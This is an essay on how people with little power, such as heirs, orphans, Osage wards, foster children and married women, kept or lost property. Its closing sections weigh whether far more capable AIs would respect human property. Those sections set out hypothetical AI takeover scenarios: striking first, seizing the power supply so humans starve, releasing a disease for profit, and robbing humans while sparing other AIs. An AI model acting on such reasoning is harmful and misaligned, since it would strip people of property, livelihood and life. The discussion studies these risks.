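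### Islamic endowments

Under Islamic law, an owner could permanently dedicate land or buildings to a purpose such as a mosque, a school or a fountain. This endowment, called a waqf, was sacred. The economist Timur Kuran argued in 2001 that owners used waqfs partly to shelter their wealth from rulers. A founder could appoint himself as the paid manager and name his descendants to succeed him. A ruler who seized a waqf risked looking impious and angering the family that lived off it.

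This protection worked fairly well, but not always. In the 1470s the Ottoman sultan Mehmed II took over thousands of villages and farms, many of which belonged to waqfs, and used them to support his cavalry. Powerful families and religious scholars were furious. After Mehmed died in 1481, his son Bayezid II needed their support and gave much of the property back. Most of the founders were dead, but their families and the scholars could influence who held the throne.

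Later rulers took waqf property more successfully. Muhammad Ali brought much of Egypt's waqf farmland under state control in the early nineteenth century. In 1826 Mahmud II began to put the large Ottoman waqfs under a central ministry, which collected their income and spent a growing part of it elsewhere. Kuran thinks the founders' instructions had made the waqfs easier to attack. A founder fixed a waqf's purpose forever, so as cities changed, many waqfs kept paying for services that fewer people wanted, and fewer people were willing to defend those waqfs.

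### The abolition of inheritance in Soviet Russia

Lenin's government abolished inheritance in April 1918. When an owner died, the state would take the estate, though close relatives could keep an estate worth up to 10,000 roubles, including a house, furniture and tools. Relatives who couldn't work could get support from a larger estate. In May the government banned large gifts, because owners could otherwise give everything away before they died. William Godwin had predicted in 1793, in a passage that Hirsch and Wang quote, that people would give their property away while alive if the law stopped them from making wills.

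The government gained little from abolishing inheritance. It had already nationalized land and banks, it took over large industry that summer, and inflation was destroying people's savings. The small estates that remained would hardly have been worth the cost of collecting. Living owners felt threatened, but the government was already taking their property, so it had no reason to worry about setting a bad example.

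By 1922 the government had reversed much of this. Its New Economic Policy allowed private trade and small businesses, and its new civil code let spouses, descendants and dependants inherit up to 10,000 gold roubles. The government removed that limit in 1926. The timing supports the idea that governments allow inheritance to encourage saving and investment. But the government restored other property rights at the same time, so it's impossible to tell from this case how much difference inheritance made.

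### Land with hundreds of heirs

In *Hodel v. Irving* (1987), the government had taken Sioux land from dead owners who had living heirs but little political power. After Congress divided reservations into individual plots, each death tended to split a plot among more heirs. The federal government held the plots in trust, so the owners often couldn't sell or divide them, whereas many Black families who inherited farms jointly were exposed to forced sales. One 40-acre Sioux plot had 439 owners, and the one with the smallest share was due one cent every 177 years. The plot was worth $8,000 and earned $1,080 a year, but the government spent an estimated $17,560 a year managing it.

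In 1983 Congress tried to stop plots from being split among heirs into ever smaller shares. Under the new law, a share would go to the tribe without compensation when its owner died if it was no more than 2% of a plot and had earned the owner less than $100 in the past year. Heirs of four Oglala Sioux owners who died that year sued over 41 shares, worth about $4,600 altogether.

The heirs argued that Congress had taken the dead owners' right to pass on their land, not that the land already belonged to the heirs. The Secretary of the Interior would normally have represented the owners' estates, but he was also in charge of carrying out the law, so the U.S. Supreme Court let the heirs bring the claim. It held unanimously that the law took property without compensation. The government's lawyers had conceded that completely abolishing the right to pass on property would probably be unconstitutional.

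Under the opinion, Congress could still forbid owners to split a share any further, or let a share pass only to someone named in the owner's will. It could not abolish both wills and automatic inheritance for these shares, especially since some heirs already owned part of the same plot and would have combined the shares by inheriting. Justice John Paul Stevens agreed with the result but objected to this reasoning, because none of the four owners had left land to such an heir.

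In this case a general rule protected weak people. Neither the dead owners nor their heirs had much influence in Congress, and the court was thinking about other owners as much as about these four. But the stakes were very low, and the land would have gone to the owners' own tribe. The case is also poor evidence that the law protects the dead when no living person acts for them, because it depended on heirs who wanted the shares enough to sue.

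### Trusts that never end

American law has recently given the dead more control over property. In a trust, a trustee manages property for other people. The rule against perpetuities used to ensure that every family trust eventually ended. Only three states had abolished the rule for trusts before 1986, according to *Perpetuities, Taxes, and Asset Protection* (Sitkoff and Schanzenbach, 2008). Twenty had by the end of 2004, and The Nation's *How the Rich Can Keep Their Homes, Businesses, Artwork, and Wealth Tax-Free* counts 28 that let trusts last forever or nearly so.

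The cause was a tax law rather than new respect for the dead. Since 1986, the federal government has let people put a limited sum in a trust that pays no further estate or gift tax for as long as the trust lasts. The limit rose from $1.5 million at death in 2005 to $15 million by 2026. Ignoring growth, a $10 million family fortune taxed at 40% at each of three later deaths would shrink to about $2.2 million. In a perpetual trust, it would stay at $10 million.

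Sitkoff and Schanzenbach used banks' reports to federal regulators to measure how much money moved. Abolishing the rule increased a state's trust assets by about $6 billion on average. For the 17 states that had abolished it by 2003, that comes to roughly $100 billion, or about a tenth of all the trust assets banks reported. The money went only to states that didn't tax the income of trusts from elsewhere, and Sitkoff and Schanzenbach found no evidence that abolishing the rule before 1986 had attracted trust business. Both results suggest that most founders wanted to avoid tax more than they wanted to control their descendants.

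South Dakota has gained more than almost any other state. Its trust companies held $350 billion in 2020 (SiouxFalls.Business, *Growth of South Dakota’s trust industry continues to accelerate*) and $814 billion at the end of 2024 (Wall Street Journal figures quoted in Dakota Free Press, *Tax Dodgers Stashing $814 Billion in South Dakota Trusts*, 2025). The South Dakota Division of Banking's *Division of Banking Industry Overview* (2026) lists 114 such companies. Not all of this money is in perpetual trusts, and rising share prices explain part of the growth.

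Most of the people who would benefit from a perpetual trust don't exist yet. If the founder already has a grandchild, the first descendants who need the rule against perpetuities abolished are usually great-great-grandchildren, since the old rule would let a trust provide for everyone before them. These descendants can't lobby for themselves, but local banks and lawyers lobby for laws that allow perpetual trusts. States collect no direct tax revenue from the trusts they attract, but the banks and lawyers earn fees, which Sitkoff and Schanzenbach think is why they lobby. Trustees can also move a trust to another state if its current state's laws become unfavorable, though this gives little protection from Congress, which could tax trusts in every state.

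The old rule also protected unborn people, by ensuring that each generation would eventually get property free of earlier owners' instructions. But hardly anyone had a strong reason to defend it. The Volokh Conspiracy reports that several state constitutions call perpetuities "contrary to the genius of a free state". The wording goes back to an early constitution of North Carolina, a state that Nonprofit Quarterly now lists among those that allow perpetual trusts.

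The loss may not matter much. Hirsch and Wang argue that one generation could deprive later ones in this way only when land was the main form of wealth. *Which the Deader Hand?* also argues that modern law has dealt with most of the original problems, such as land that nobody could sell. It opposes an American Law Institute proposal to revive the rule.

Perpetual trusts will become harder to run as families grow. The law professor Lawrence Waggoner calculated that an average trust would have about 114,500 living beneficiaries after 350 years, far more than the 439 owners of the Sioux plot. Nearly all the trusts that states have permitted since 1986 are less than forty years old, and many of their founders' children are still alive. English monasteries had held some of their land for more than five hundred years when Henry VIII took it.

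## Children, wards and married women

Unborn people can't sue the trustees who manage their property, and small children can't sue their guardians. Children who own houses, land or shares have usually inherited them from a parent. They can't vote, and the law puts someone else in charge of their property until they grow up, which makes it easy for that person to steal it.

### How guardianship protects a child's property

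In most American states, a court appoints the guardian of a child's property. The guardian has to list everything the child owns and often has to buy a bond, which is an insurer's promise to compensate the child for any theft. The guardian also files regular accounts and needs the judge's permission to sell land. Guardians who lose money through carelessness or buy the child's property for themselves have to repay the loss.

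Suppose a four-year-old inherits $200,000 and her guardian spends $50,000 of it on a boat. If the judge asks for receipts, the insurer repays the girl and pursues the guardian. If nobody checks the accounts, she may not discover the loss until she is 18, when the guardian may have nothing left. Courts generally let wards sue once they come of age, which gives her some power later. Until then, she depends on the penalties that people independent of the guardian impose (O in the taker's choice).

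Medieval English law shows how much depends on the guardian's incentives. When a tenant who held land in return for military service died and left a young heir, his lord took over the land. The lord had to support the heir and not ruin the estate, but he kept the profits until the heir came of age. He could also sell the right to arrange the heir's marriage. If the land was held for rent, the guardian was instead the nearest relative who could not inherit it. The fifteenth-century judge Sir John Fortescue explained that giving a child to the person next in line to inherit would be like giving a lamb to a wolf. This guardian also had to account to the heir for the profits.

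Parliament abolished the lords' right in 1660. Its members were mostly landowners, and any of them might die before his son grew up, so they had a personal reason to protect orphans. They compensated the king with a tax on beer and other drinks, which passed much of the cost to people who had no estates.

The City of London had a court for the orphans of its freemen, the men entitled to trade there. The court made executors account for the children's inheritance, and the executors often deposited the money in the City's treasury, which promised interest. But the City spent the deposits, and in 1683 it stopped repaying them. The orphans could hardly rely on their court to collect the debt, because its judges were the mayor and aldermen who governed the City.

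The orphans and their families petitioned Parliament for years. In 1694 Parliament turned the more than £700,000 that the City owed them and its other creditors into a permanent debt paying 4% a year, funded partly by a tax on coal. The City bribed the Speaker of the House of Commons, Sir John Trevor, with 1,000 guineas for his help with the bill, and the Commons expelled him when it found out.

### Oklahoma's guardians

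In 1908 Congress put the property of Native children in eastern Oklahoma under the state's county courts. Many of these children owned plots from the government's division of tribal land, and some plots turned out to contain oil. Farther north, each enrolled member of the Osage Nation had a share in the tribe's oil income. Officials classed many Osage adults as unable to manage money, and courts gave them guardians, as they did for children.

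In late 1923 the Indian Rights Association, a reform group in Philadelphia, sent three people to investigate, according to BA Sentinel's *Investigation reveals dark depths of Indigenous probate crime coverup*. One of them was the Yankton Sioux writer Zitkala-Sa, also known as Gertrude Bonnin. She described a Choctaw girl called Ledcie Stechi, whose uncle was her guardian until prospectors found oil on 20 acres of her land. A local bank owner's lawyer then helped force the uncle out, and the bank owner became her guardian.

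The new guardian allowed Ledcie and her grandmother $15 a month in credit at a store. In 1922 he tried to sell ten acres of her oil land, appraised at $90,000, for $2,000. Someone blocked the sale, and her allowance rose to $200 a month, but the following spring she weighed about 47 pounds and had malaria. She recovered under medical care and started school, but then her guardian demanded her back. She died that August. Her grandmother, who inherited the estate, suspected poison and asked unsuccessfully for the body to be examined. The court appointed a guardian for the grandmother too, despite her protests.

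The usual safeguards existed in these counties. A former county judge was the guardian of a blind Osage man. According to Zitkala-Sa, the guardian transferred a $2,400 house to his own sister-in-law for $1, and she sold it to the ward for $4,800. In the accounts, that would look like an ordinary purchase. Another guardian made Martha Axe Roberts, a Shawnee woman with inherited Osage shares, buy everything at his store. He also charged her $2,750 for eight months of gasoline, which his father-in-law sold. The judge who had appointed this guardian approved the bill, and later represented him in court when Roberts complained. The judge's successor dismissed her case within half an hour.

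*Oklahoma's poor rich Indians*, the Indian Rights Association's 1924 report, called this "legalized robbery". Its investigators wanted to shock Congress, so they had reason to pick the worst cases, and the report can't show how many guardians were honest. However, Zitkala-Sa reported that administering a Native estate cost many times as much as administering a white one. If so, the same courts did a better job when the owners belonged to the judges' own community, and white parents had little reason to fear the same treatment for their own children.

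The House of Representatives held hearings in late 1924 solely because of the report, according to the library record for the House Committee on Indian Affairs' *Investigation of the administration of Indian affairs in the state of Oklahoma* (1924). But Congress left the county courts in charge. Zitkala-Sa pointed out that most of the owners did not vote. The people who profited from their estates were influential in Oklahoma.

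### Foster children's benefits

When an American worker dies, Social Security usually pays a monthly benefit to each of the worker's young children. If a child is in foster care, the state often receives the money as the child's "representative payee" and must spend it on the child's needs. For decades, most states chose to pay themselves, like the guardian with the store, by spending the money on foster care they were already required to provide. A child without benefits got the same care free, so the money left the child no better off.

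In *Washington State Department of Social and Health Services v. Guardianship Estate of Keffeler* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously allowed a state to keep Social Security benefits it received as payee for children in its care. Federal law stops creditors from using legal process to seize these benefits, but the justices held that the state had seized nothing because it already had the money. They also worried that states would stop applying for benefits on children's behalf if they couldn't keep them. This was a real risk for children who would otherwise get nothing, though a child whose state keeps the whole benefit gets nothing extra either.

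Justin Kasieta was 13 when his father died, and he later entered foster care in Michigan. The state took about $18,000 of his benefits over three years, as Mencarini (2026) reports in *Michigan under pressure to end ‘orphan tax’ on benefits for foster youth*. Kasieta found out by questioning his caseworker for months. Many foster children never learn that the money exists, according to Peterson (2026) in *West Virginia will stop intercepting survivors’ benefits from foster kids*, so they have little chance to object to losing it.

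*End the Orphan Tax* (Kasieta, 2026) cites a Congressional Research Service figure that states took $179 million from foster children in 2018, though some states did not report. Michigan Public's *Trump administration tells states to end 'orphan tax' on foster kids* (2026) reports that a federal official, Alex Adams, puts survivor benefits at only about $34 million nationwide. The larger figure appears to include disability benefits, which states also take.

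States reformed quickly once the federal government pressed them to. Only 11 had stopped taking children's survivor benefits by December 2025, when the federal Administration for Children and Families (ACF) wrote to the governors of the other 39 (ACF, 2025). By mid-July 2026, 30 states had ended or substantially reformed the practice, according to ACF's *30 States Have Ended the “Orphan Tax”* (2026). Oklahoma stopped that summer (News From The States, 2026). By 16 November the total was 41, according to ACF's parent department, HHS (2026). Some states have made only partial reforms. Michigan, for example, has saved only a portion of the money for the children since October.

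Foster children had gained no power in the meantime. Journalists had exposed the practice in 2021, and former foster children such as Kasieta campaigned against it as adults. Adams said there was "no moral justification" for charging orphans, and some conservatives objected to a government taking private assets. So conscience and a general rule against taking property both seem to have helped. But giving up survivor benefits cost governments little, less than 1% of what they spend on child welfare. Most states still take disability benefits, which are probably worth much more. Returning that money also takes extra work and perhaps a new federal law, because children can lose disability benefits if they save too much of them.

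### Why men gave up control of their wives' property

Until the nineteenth century, English and American law gave married women less protection than it gave wards. Under a doctrine called coverture, a husband owned his wife's wages and controlled the property she brought to the marriage, and unlike a guardian, he didn't have to file accounts. She couldn't make a contract or sue, though a single woman could do both.

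Maine let married women own separate property in 1844, and New York followed in 1848. By 1880, 30 of the 38 states let wives control both their property and their earnings (Geddes and Lueck, 2001, *The Gains from Self-Ownership and the Expansion of Women's Rights*). In both the United States and England, all-male legislatures answering to male voters gave up a large privilege by passing such laws. Only four states let women vote in state elections before 1900. England passed its main property acts in 1870 and 1882, but most women there could not vote until 1918.

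Some rich families had already used marriage settlements to keep a wife's property out of her husband's control. The husband had to agree, but before the wedding the bride's family could refuse the match or withhold the money. The bride would lose this bargaining power once she married, much as an old farmer would once he handed over his land. Most families had too little property to make a settlement worthwhile.

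*Women's Liberation* (Doepke and Tertilt 2009) offers an explanation for the change in the law. In the model, every man would like his own wife to have no rights, but he would like other men's wives to have them because his daughters will be among those wives. The law has to treat all wives alike, so he must weigh his own privileges against his descendants' welfare.

Leaving out the number of children, a man's well-being in the model is

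log(own consumption) + σ log(wife's consumption) + γ × (average well-being of his sons and daughters)

Here σ is how much a husband cares about his wife's consumption compared with his own, and γ is how much a parent cares about their children. In their numerical example, Doepke and Tertilt set σ at 0.66 and γ at 0.4 for men and 0.45 for women. A husband with all the power and 100 to divide would then keep about 60 and give his wife about 40. If she had equal power, each would get 50.

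Equal power is as bad for the husband as losing about 3.4% of his own consumption, after allowing for the partial value he places on his wife's gain. Each married son loses the same, but each married daughter gains the equivalent of about 11%. The combined effects on his children and all later generations, discounted as in the model, are worth about 2.5% of his consumption to him. That is less than the 3.4% he gives up, so he votes against the reform if concern for his daughters is his only reason to support it.

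In Doepke and Tertilt's model, men vote for women's rights once the return to education is high enough. They assume that mothers care more than fathers about their children's welfare, so mothers with more power will insist on more education. When education pays well, a man gains from this in two ways. His daughters can get his grandchildren better schooling than his sons-in-law would have chosen. His own children will also find better-educated husbands and wives, because other men's wives will have insisted on schooling too. He couldn't arrange this by contract with every family his children might marry into, but a law can do it.

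The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If mothers and fathers cared equally about their children, the return to education would make no difference. If a family gained nothing from other families' schooling, a high return would make men prefer to keep their power.

### Testing the explanation

Geddes and Lueck compared American states at each census from 1850 to 1920. States were more likely to have passed both property and earnings acts if more of their people lived in large cities, more girls went to school and wealth per person was higher. A state with average values for all three had roughly a 75% chance of having both acts. If all three were one standard deviation below average, the chance fell to between 12% and 20%.

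This fits Doepke and Tertilt's theory. Geddes and Lueck argue instead that coverture became wasteful as skilled work grew more valuable, because a wife had little reason to learn a trade if her husband owned her wages, and he couldn't easily supervise skilled work. They think husbands gained from making their wives more productive. Doepke and Tertilt reply that very few wives had paid jobs, only about 5% even in 1920. They also cite a study by Roberts, who found that more women worked in the states without these laws. In Doepke and Tertilt's reading of debates in England and the United States, arguments about men's rights gradually gave way to arguments about children's needs.

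Later evidence supports the part of the model in which mothers use their new power for their children. *Empowered Mothers, Empowered Generations* (Arenas-Arroyo and Wurm, 2025) found that property and earnings acts reduced child mortality, led women to have fewer children, and increased children's schooling. These results can't show that legislators voted for the acts because they expected such effects.

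Women also had some power before these acts. Geddes and Lueck found that states where women had organized for the vote were more likely to pass the acts, though historians have found little campaigning for them by women's groups. Husbands also depended on their wives' work and goodwill at home, but wives had always had that power, so it can't easily explain why the law changed when it did.

These rights gave women power. Roehrkasse found in *States of Disunion* that wives left unhappy marriages more often after the reforms, because they could support themselves. If a husband later wanted his wife's property back, she could have left and taken it with her.

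### When the stronger party isn't family

A man in Doepke and Tertilt's model who doesn't care about any children loses 3.4% from reform and gains nothing, however well education pays. The same is true of a man who loves his children but knows that none of them will belong to the weaker group or marry into it. Most white settlers were in roughly that position when they took land from Native nations.

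Being related isn't enough either, because kinship protects an owner only if the stronger relative accepts it as a reason for restraint. Many American slaveholders had children with women they enslaved. The law made those children slaves, and most of their fathers left them enslaved.

Kinship can create a motive for theft or murder, as Fortescue's remark about the wolf suggests. In the 1920s several white men married into Osage families, and a husband could inherit his wife's share of the oil income. Ernest Burkhart had children with his Osage wife, Mollie, yet he helped his uncle arrange the murder of her relatives so that their shares would pass to her. He pleaded guilty in 1926. In 1925 Congress had barred people who weren't Osage from inheriting shares from anyone of at least half Osage ancestry, so a man like Burkhart could no longer inherit his wife's share.

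## Which pattern humans would fall into beside far stronger AI

Men voted for married women's property laws partly for their daughters' sake, and most workers have a reason to protect old people's property because they expect to grow old themselves. AI systems won't have human daughters or become human. People who think humans could keep their property beside much more capable AIs therefore rely mainly on the argument that the AIs would need property law themselves.

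### A law that AIs need among themselves

Robin Hanson wrote his Overcoming Bias post after asking his students what kind of robots they would want. Most preferred weak, low-status robots with no values of their own. Experts at a workshop around the same time accepted powerful robots but thought it very important to give them the right values. Hanson thinks both groups missed the main point, which is whether the robots obey the law.

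Hanson's argument depends on robots using the same law among themselves as they use with humans. If they do, they can't let that law weaken without losing their own protection. Hanson doesn't explain why they would keep to a single law, when for centuries slave societies had one law for owners and another for slaves.

In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi tries to explain why far stronger AIs might leave human property alone. He proposes letting future AIs earn wages and own property once they have consistent goals of their own. For some time these AIs would be better than people at some jobs and worse at others, so the two would work together under human law, and the AIs would save and invest. By the time people had no useful work left, the AIs' wealth would depend on the same deeds, shares and contracts as everyone else's. If some AIs then seized human property, other AIs would have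 reason to think they were next. Many would stop working and investing, leaving less for the thieves to buy.

Assadi illustrates this with Alaska, whose property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war. He thinks they hold back partly because they care about Alaskans, but mainly because a seizure would make everyone's property less secure. The arithmetic partly supports this explanation. If about 340 million other Americans divided Alaska's property equally, each would get about $3,000. Someone with the average American wealth of around $500,000 would lose by the seizure if it raised their risk of losing everything by more than 0.6 percentage points.

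But Alaskans also have two senators, a lot of guns and relatives in other states. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, host Daniel Filan adds that his own position is much like an Alaskan's. An AI that did all the valuable work would not be in the same position as a human who did none.

Assadi's main historical evidence has a similar weakness. Between 1918 and 1921 the Bolsheviks nationalized industry, requisitioned crops and abolished private trade. Industrial output fell by about 80% and the grain harvest by about 40%. Civil war caused part of this collapse. The Bolsheviks also took from the people who ran the factories and grew the grain, so the episode is weak evidence about taking only from owners who produce nothing.

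Assadi accepts that AIs might switch to another rule if it suited them better, and he considers three:

- Only a single superintelligent AI has property. One AI would have to overtake everyone else very quickly, and Assadi puts the chance of a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, at 5–10%.
- Only entities with superhuman skill at coordinating have property. Assadi replies that even fully rational parties fail to agree when they have reason to hide what they know or can't bind themselves to keep a promise.
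- Only AIs have property, simply because they are AIs. Assadi thinks that conflicts between mixed groups of humans and AIs are more likely, unless humans make the division matter by denying AIs any rights.

On the podcast, his personal guess was that the risk of human extinction or something similarly bad is roughly 5–10% if AIs get property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. Much of the remaining risk comes from the case of a single AI that needs nobody else, where he agrees that property rights would not help.

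### What humans would have to sell

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, rely on trade instead of precedent. They consider AIs that are about as capable as people, plan ahead and have goals that conflict with human ones. Today's law treats such an AI as the property of a company, which can switch it off. Each side therefore has a reason to strike first:

| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
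|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans leave the AI alone | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets 1,000 instead of the 3,000 it would get if neither attacked. A contract not to attack wouldn't help, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it.

Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for harm, so that the two sides could make many small deals. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, for example. If each deal is worth 3 to each side, each gains more than 5,000 after 1,667 deals, and attacking is no longer worthwhile.

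This calculation values distant gains as highly as immediate ones. If the two sides discount later gains, even an endless series of deals may be worth less than attacking, although Salib and Goldstein write that discounting would in general only mean more deals are needed. If each side values the next deal at 99% of the present one, an endless series is worth 3 / 0.01 = 300 today, far less than the 5,000 from attacking. Trade is worth more than attacking only if that percentage is above 99.94%. For parties that make a deal every day, this means valuing next year's gains at about 80% of today's or more, which is plausible. For parties that make one deal a year, it requires almost unlimited patience. Even when trade is worth more than attacking, a side that expects an attack does better by attacking, and Salib and Goldstein think legal rights would help each side to expect peace.

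An AI that gains from trade in general might still profit from a particular crime. The essay *Consider granting AIs freedom* imagines an AI that wants only paperclips and is about as capable as a person. If it can buy paperclips legally, it has little reason to risk punishment for theft. A critic replied with an AI that could double its wealth by releasing a disease that killed some of the people it did business with, at a 40% risk of getting caught. Even if getting caught means losing everything, the crime raises its expected wealth from 100 to 0.6 × 200 = 120. The AI also can't catch the disease, so it has less to fear from this crime than a human would.

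Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their case fails if humans have nothing to offer. People could sell land and minerals, but only once. They might be able to sell their work for longer, because of comparative advantage. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in fees. She does better to pay an accountant $300, even if the accountant takes an hour. In the same way, an AI might pay people to look after its servers so that it could use its chips for something more valuable.

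An AI can copy itself, so it won't run short of time as the lawyer does. It matters more whether the AI runs short of something that people also need. If looking after a server takes $100 worth of chip time, and a worker needs $20 worth of food, space and energy, the AI hires the worker. If energy becomes so scarce that the worker's needs cost $200, it doesn't. Salib and Goldstein conclude that the AI would then do best to seize the world's power supply and let humans starve. Something similar happened to working animals in the United States, which had more than 20 million horses and mules around 1915. A horse could still pull a cart after engines became cheap, but its work was no longer worth the cost of its feed.

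Humans also gain less from threatening to fight back as AIs grow stronger. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, each side has an even chance of winning a war that would destroy 20% of all resources. Each can expect 40% from fighting, so any split that gives both at least 40% is better than war. If the AI had a 99% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1%, it could expect about 98% from fighting, so it would accept only a deal that left humans at most 2%. In an economy a thousand times larger than today's, 2% would be 20 times the size of today's entire economy. Hanson likewise expects a small share of a very rich world to keep humans comfortable. But the AI would have to keep honouring the bargain after humans became even weaker.

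### Property rights without humans

In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AIs could respect each other's property and ignore everyone else's. People who see a farmer take eggs from a hen don't consider him a thief or refuse to do business with him. Likewise, an AI that took human property might not harm its reputation among other AIs.

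Yudkowsky and Soares add that AIs may not need to judge one another by reputation. They might inspect each other's minds for dishonest plans, redesign themselves to be easier to inspect, or jointly build a third AI that both trust. Assadi replies that neural networks are opaque even to themselves, and that one party could hide a flaw in a jointly built AI. Nobody knows how well AIs will inspect each other's minds, but any progress at this weakens the argument from precedent, which holds that how an AI treats humans is a clue to how it will treat other AIs.

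They also imagine a city whose laws give most of the property to mice and require people to obey the mice's decisions. This arrangement would predictably end, though it is hard to predict how. The comparison is unfair to humans, since mice can't read a contract or hire a lawyer. But it is apt in that humans own almost everything now, so AIs would have more to gain by taking it.

Assadi thinks humans don't trade with ants mainly because nobody can explain an offer to an ant, whereas AIs will be able to talk to people. He compares humans to a man selling ice cream on a beach, who may never understand how Amazon runs its business but is in no danger of having Amazon seize his property. However, the ice cream seller has a government to protect him, and Amazon has to obey it too, so the comparison would be closer if Amazon were the government.

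Filan raises the harder case of how humans treat pigs. Humans may soon live beside something more capable than themselves, so if fear of precedent were a strong motive, they should be sparing weaker animals to set a good example, but they aren't. Assadi answers that most people have never thought about the precedent, whereas AIs will know that more capable AIs are coming. He also points out that pigs don't refrain from killing in return. But Filan thinks vegetarians are a minority even among people who work on AI risk, who have thought about stronger AIs. This is some evidence that the motive is weak, although eating meat probably has little effect on how future AIs will behave.

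### Would useful AIs defend useless humans?

Filan's main objection is that AIs could tell apart owners who do something useful and owners who don't. Weaker AIs that still had jobs could then watch other AIs rob humans and feel safe themselves.

Assadi replies that today's useful AIs will become obsolete too. They will then have savings and no work, like humans, so a rule that lets others rob the useless would also threaten them. He suggests that some AIs might want to retire. He also asks why engineers couldn't upgrade humans if they could keep upgrading old AIs to prevent them from becoming obsolete. Filan thinks upgrading AIs would be easier, because engineers can design AIs to be upgraded and look up how they were trained.

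Which pattern humans would fall into depends largely on how the robbers define their victims. An AI that expects to become obsolete has a reason to object if they rob everyone who doesn't work, but less reason if they rob only humans, since it could never become one. In the earlier models, bystanders had little to fear from a robbery whose victims had a mark that no bystander could acquire. An AI might still doubt that the robbery would stop with humans, especially if its own model line was old and easy to identify. The last generation of AIs, if there is one, would have no successors to worry about.

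Assadi also thinks the weaker AIs could strike. Suppose the strongest AIs pay them 400 a year, and after a seizure of human property the weaker AIs demand 5% more because they no longer trust their savings to last. The seizure then costs the strongest AIs 20 a year, so they would leave human property alone if it yielded 10 a year, but not if it yielded 100. A strike therefore protects a small human share of the economy better than a large one. Assadi expects AIs to own most property eventually by earning and investing more. This danger would be greatest before then, while the human share is still large, although humans would also have more power.

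On AXRP, Filan suggested that the strongest AIs could destroy the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the same computers. Assadi replied that the weaker AIs could threaten to wreck those computers first. He added that small, cheap models may always be best for repetitive work, so the strongest AIs would just have to replace the ones they destroyed. But they could build the replacements without letting them own anything.

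Filan's other objection is that one breach of property rights makes the next more likely. He imagines that each AI has a 0.5% chance of seizing something from humans. With 200 AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. Others would then have less reason to hold back. Assadi finds this "somewhat concerning" and hopes that AIs would police one another, as he thinks the United States should have policed the settlers who invaded Cherokee land. The example works against his hope, because the government had the means to remove those settlers and mostly didn't use them.

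### Losing property within the law

AIs that controlled a government could also take human property through taxes. A land tax is a general rule, and economists often favour it because it doesn't discourage building. A retired woman might own a house on land that a data centre operator would rent for $200,000 a year. A tax of 80% of the land's rental value would cost her $160,000 a year, which she couldn't pay, so she would have to sell. A buyer could keep $40,000 a year after tax, and at an interest rate of 5% would pay about $800,000 for the land. If AIs wanted land just as much everywhere else, that money would cover the rent on a similar plot for only four years.

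The tax would apply equally to AIs, but they could pay it by putting the land to its most profitable use. People need land and energy for homes, food and heating, uses that may be much less profitable than running chips. The tax could ruin one group without naming it, like the law on dividing inherited farms. A tax on energy use or carbon could have a similar effect.

One answer is that owners of company shares would grow richer along with the economy. If share values grew by 30% a year, $100,000 in shares would become about $1.4 million in ten years, and their owner might be able to pay the higher rents. Someone who owned only a house or a fixed pension would fall behind. AIs with idle land or savings might also oppose a heavy tax on unproductive property, but they could support one that applied only to uses that humans need and AIs don't.

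Salib and Goldstein ask whether AIs would need votes to protect their property from taxation by human governments. They point out that foreign companies and immigrants own property in many countries without voting, and governments rarely tax them so heavily that their rights become worthless, because that would destroy the benefits of trading with them. If AIs ran the government and humans had no votes, the same incentive would protect humans only while they still had something to trade.

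Humans could lose control of governments without a coup. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued that economies and states serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces people in these roles, governments and companies have less reason to respond to what people want, even if no AI plans to take over. Elections might continue for a long time but decide less and less. This fits the history of the vote, since many groups gained it when they could threaten or offer something.

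Secure property would also do little for people who own almost nothing. The poorer half of the world's adults have about 2% of its wealth and live mainly by working. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that if machines could fully replace labour, wealth would become extremely concentrated among people who already owned capital. They favoured heavy, internationally coordinated taxes on the rich to prevent this. Most people could therefore fare worse under a system that never touched anyone's property than under one that redistributed some of it. Wealthy humans might lose property to other humans through such taxes well before they lost any to AIs.

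### What AIs can own today

No country appears to let an AI own property in its own name. Salib and Goldstein write that AIs are themselves property under current law and can't make enforceable contracts. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most advanced robots, but the Commission did not propose one. Some American states have since passed laws against recognizing AI as a legal person, including Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024.

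There may be ways around this. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that under some American company laws, a person could set up a limited liability company, put software in charge of it and then withdraw. The company would own the property, and the software would decide what to do with it. Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept this. An AI can also control a cryptocurrency wallet if it has the password. In Barzel and Allen's terms, it would have some economic rights over the money but no legal right to it.

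Assadi's argument therefore doesn't yet apply, because an AI that owns nothing has no savings to lose if property rights collapse. Salib and Goldstein take seriously the risk that AIs with property rights could use their wealth to buy more computing power and weapons until they no longer needed to trade. They would deny AIs any right to improve or copy themselves, and would let them keep property only if they didn't use it to increase their ability to harm people. They argue that AIs with property would be easier to punish because they would have something to lose. Humans would still need enough power to carry out the punishment.

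### How gradual the change will be

Assadi expects AIs to have time to become dependent on human property law because he thinks they will improve gradually. He judges this by r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research effort. If AI does all the research, so that twice the efficiency means twice the research, progress speeds up when r is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1. For example, if the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months, the next two take about 8.5 and 6 months when r is 2, but 24 and 48 months when r is 0.5.

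Assadi thinks there is about an even chance that r has recently been above 1. He lowers the odds of an explosion to 5–10% because AI has so far relied on growing supplies of chips and data, and an explosion would leave no time to add much of either. He published this estimate before the best evidence on the question appeared.

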